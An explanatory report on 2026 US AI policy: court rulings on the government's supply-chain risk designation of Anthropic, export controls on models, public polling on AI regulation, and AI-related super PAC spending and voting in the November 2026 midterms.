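Two courts ruled differently on two versions of the designation, each made under a different law. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic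 asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Every developer can influence its models by updating them, adding restrictions or refusing certain requests. If that ability is enough to make a supplier a risk, officials could apply the label to almost any AI company they fell out with. The California ruling sets a limit, since even a broad security power doesn't allow officials to punish speech. But a company has to prove in court that punishing speech was the motive, and it may lose customers while it waits for a ruling.

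The designation also affects how people see the June export order. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told Breaking Defense that even if the jailbreak was a legitimate concern, the order "smacks of an ongoing vendetta" against Anthropic and Amodei. Thierer said in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted toward "taking down Anthropic".

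The evidence of unequal treatment is fairly strong. Anthropic got a binding order with 90 minutes' notice, while OpenAI got a request before its launch. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though, by Anthropic's account, it could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The evidence of a vendetta against Anthropic is weaker. The complaint came from Amazon, an Anthropic business partner. Officials lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and they also slowed OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. They may have used a softer method with OpenAI because they had learned from the first attempt, or because they could speak to the company before its model was public. The internal messages that would settle the question are not public.

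### Expertise in government

Some of what looks like favoritism may be due to a lack of preparation. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that fewer than 1 percent of people with doctorates in AI go into government, and that CAISI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had been sidelined and underfunded. Axios put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, while ABC News reported $10 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do its work under Trump's AI Action Plan, more than five times either figure.

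The government handled its second case better than its first. It spoke to OpenAI before the launch instead of three days after, and customers didn't lose a product they already depended on. Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden technology official, told Axios that working out rules for powerful models was now right for both the companies and the government, but that "we should never have been here".

It is much harder to say whether these interventions made anyone safer. The government has not shown that an attacker used the Amazon technique, or that the two-week delay of GPT-5.6 led anybody to fix a flaw. The benefit could still be real. If trusted partners used those two weeks to repair software before criminals had the model, there would be little public evidence of it, because the attacks would never have happened and the companies would have little reason to disclose how vulnerable they had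 been.

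## What the public thinks and how it voted

Most Americans want stricter AI safeguards than the Trump administration has adopted, but many doubt that the government would regulate AI well. Pollsters conducted three national polls in late September 2026, after Amodei had called for a slowdown and before Trump and the six companies signed the September accord.

### The September polls

Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online for Reuters from 17 to 20 September, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported that 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The poll also found that 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13 percent thought it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. Many respondents lacked confidence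 that the companies could regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

A week later, a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults found even larger majorities. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 91 percent thought it very or somewhat important for the country to set AI guardrails, and 81 percent thought safety should come before innovation.

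The largest of the three polls came from AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The center interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly.

This support for regulation predates the summer's hacking incidents. In August 2025, 68 percent of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The incidents may have made people gloomier, but the evidence is weak. Lange reported that the share who thought AI was harming society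 rose from 36 to 39 percent between August and September, which is within the margin of error.

### Whom people trust to make the rules

When pollsters ask people to choose between government and companies, most choose government. In June 2026 voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent, according to AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). They also preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65 to 22 percent. Trump had ordered a voluntary review that month. Most voters also accepted a role for the states. Twenty percent thought states should be free to make their own AI rules permanently, and 50 percent thought they should be free to do so until a federal law is in place. Sixteen percent wanted no state regulation of AI at all. AIPI is an advocacy group that chooses its own questions, so its exact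 margins warrant some caution, but the Reuters/Ipsos results lean in the same direction.

People can prefer the government to the companies without trusting it much. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that 44 percent of adults trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47 percent have little or no trust. In a CBS News poll, most people doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI.

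Pew's earlier report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the views of 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts, surveyed in the second half of 2024. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. But majorities of both groups, 62 percent of the public and 53 percent of the experts, had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Majorities also worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far (58 percent of the public and 56 percent of the experts). At least a fifth of the public must have held both views, since 62 and 58 add up to 120.

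Those views are compatible. Someone who thinks poorly of the city's building inspectors may still want inspections if the alternative is to take the builder's word. The builders in this case are AI companies, and 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents did not trust their leaders.

### Differences by party

Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) think AI is moving too fast, according to Labow. Most Republicans therefore disagree with Trump about the pace. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67 percent of all adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. The Democratic Party had gained little from this a month before the midterms. Twenty-three percent of adults trusted it more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

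Democrats and Republicans agree more about the goal of AI regulation than about whether to work with other countries on it. In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans wanted to prioritize protecting the public interest. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. This split could be a problem for Altman and Amodei, who both want international agreements.

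CBS News found that Republicans were also more evenly split than Democrats and independents on whether government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, so this gap might close or reverse under a Democratic president.

### How wording changes the answers

Nearly everyone supports "guardrails" when the question includes no downside. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters about a risk Trump often raises, losing to China, and the result was much closer. The table shows how answers vary with the tradeoff presented.

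| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Whether safety should come before innovation | 81% yes |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether safe and responsible development matters more than staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Whether staying ahead of China is important | 69% yes |
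| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Whether competing with China should be a high priority for the government | Slightly under half yes |
| Napolitan, March 2026 | Whether limited regulation is a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China take the lead | 43% limited regulation, 33% strict rules, 23% unsure |

The majority answers to these questions are consistent with each other. Most people want safety and also want to stay ahead of China, so the results depend on whether the pollster makes them choose. The Napolitan question probably comes closest to the choice Trump describes, but more people still feared too little regulation than too much. The question is also based on the assumption that strict rules might cause the United States to lose its lead, which is one of the points in dispute.

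The same problem affects questions about slowing AI development. Reuters/Ipsos found 55 percent in favor of a slowdown. A week later, Quinnipiac found nearly eight in ten in favor of slowing or stopping development to understand the safety risks better. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a week. The Quinnipiac figure combines two policies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

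A pollster can also change an answer by adding an option. AIPI found that support for banning local data centers, the buildings that house the computers that run AI, fell from 57 to 38 percent when it offered safety standards as an alternative. Some people who say they want a ban may prefer rules for AI. Background information can have a similar effect. In another June survey, AIPI (2026) began a question by telling respondents that federal experts had been working with companies to test advanced models. Many respondents had probably never heard of this, so their answers may not match the wider public's views.

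Better-worded poll questions would still not show which institution would work best. A poll in Gujarat could have measured residents' trust in the pollution auditors, but engineers had to take measurements to discover that the auditors' readings were false. "Government-led standards" could also mean California's disclosure law, a licensing agency, or a letter from the Commerce Department, and someone who supports one of these may oppose another.

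Polls are better evidence of public consent than election results are. Only 31 percent of adults approve of how Trump is dealing with AI, so it is hard to argue that the public has endorsed leaving safeguards to the companies.

### Campaign money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the elections of 3 November 2026. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who also gave to the president's committee, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one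 arm for each party.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counted $44.4 million in reported spending for or against candidates up to 6 November by groups that favor safety or oppose the industry's influence, compared with $27.9 million by the industry's deregulatory wing. Much of the safety money came from Anthropic and its staff, so the spending was partly a contest between AI companies.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give Leading the Future a nominee opposed to regulation.

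In the general election, Leading the Future spent most of its money on safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage found that the network lost every competitive race it entered that day.

Backing candidates in safe seats can make a group's record look much better than it is. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The often-repeated total of $250 million in "crypto and AI" spending can also mislead, since crypto groups spent about $170 million of it.

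Public First's results mostly followed party lines. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, and the Republicans it backed mostly lost. Given those Republican losses, Hashim (2026) was too generous in writing that the safety groups "won big" in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. Guardrails Alliance attacks candidates it links to the AI industry, and all five of its general-election targets lost. But four were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the money's effect from the wave. The loss of the fifth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is harder to attribute to the wave because he was a Democrat.

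### How far AI moved votes

Analysts disagree about how AI affected the election result, partly because polls produced such different numbers. Shortly before the election, an NBC News poll found that 3 percent of voters considered AI data centers the country's most important issue. Afterward, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan reported that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) noted that a majority in exit polls called AI data centers a crucial or major factor.

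These results can all be right, because a voter who has to name one issue will probably choose the cost of living, but can call prices, corruption and data centers all major factors when asked about each issue separately. Reason argues that the issues also overlap, because voters' main worry about data centers is higher electricity bills.

Reason concluded that voters had punished Trump's party for his support of data centers. Hashim thinks AI did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) took a middle position, writing that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and anger about corruption.

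Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used figures to support the view that AI mattered a great deal. Newsweek had rated members of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost were AI "boosters". But this is weak evidence without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, because if most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would be too.

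Two other findings suggest a smaller effect. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted mainly for Republicans. Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason's explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats may also have run these ads more often in difficult races.

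The local ballot measures are the clearest evidence, because people voted on data centers alone. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Mills reported that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes. But people had local reasons to object, such as electricity bills and water use, so the results are little evidence of who they think should test a model for its ability to design a pathogen.

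Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, nevertheless argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed AI guardrails. Buchanan's polling gives her some support. When he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters apparently want Congress to act on AI, but few chose their representatives for that reason, so a member who votes against a particular safety bill may face little risk at the next election.
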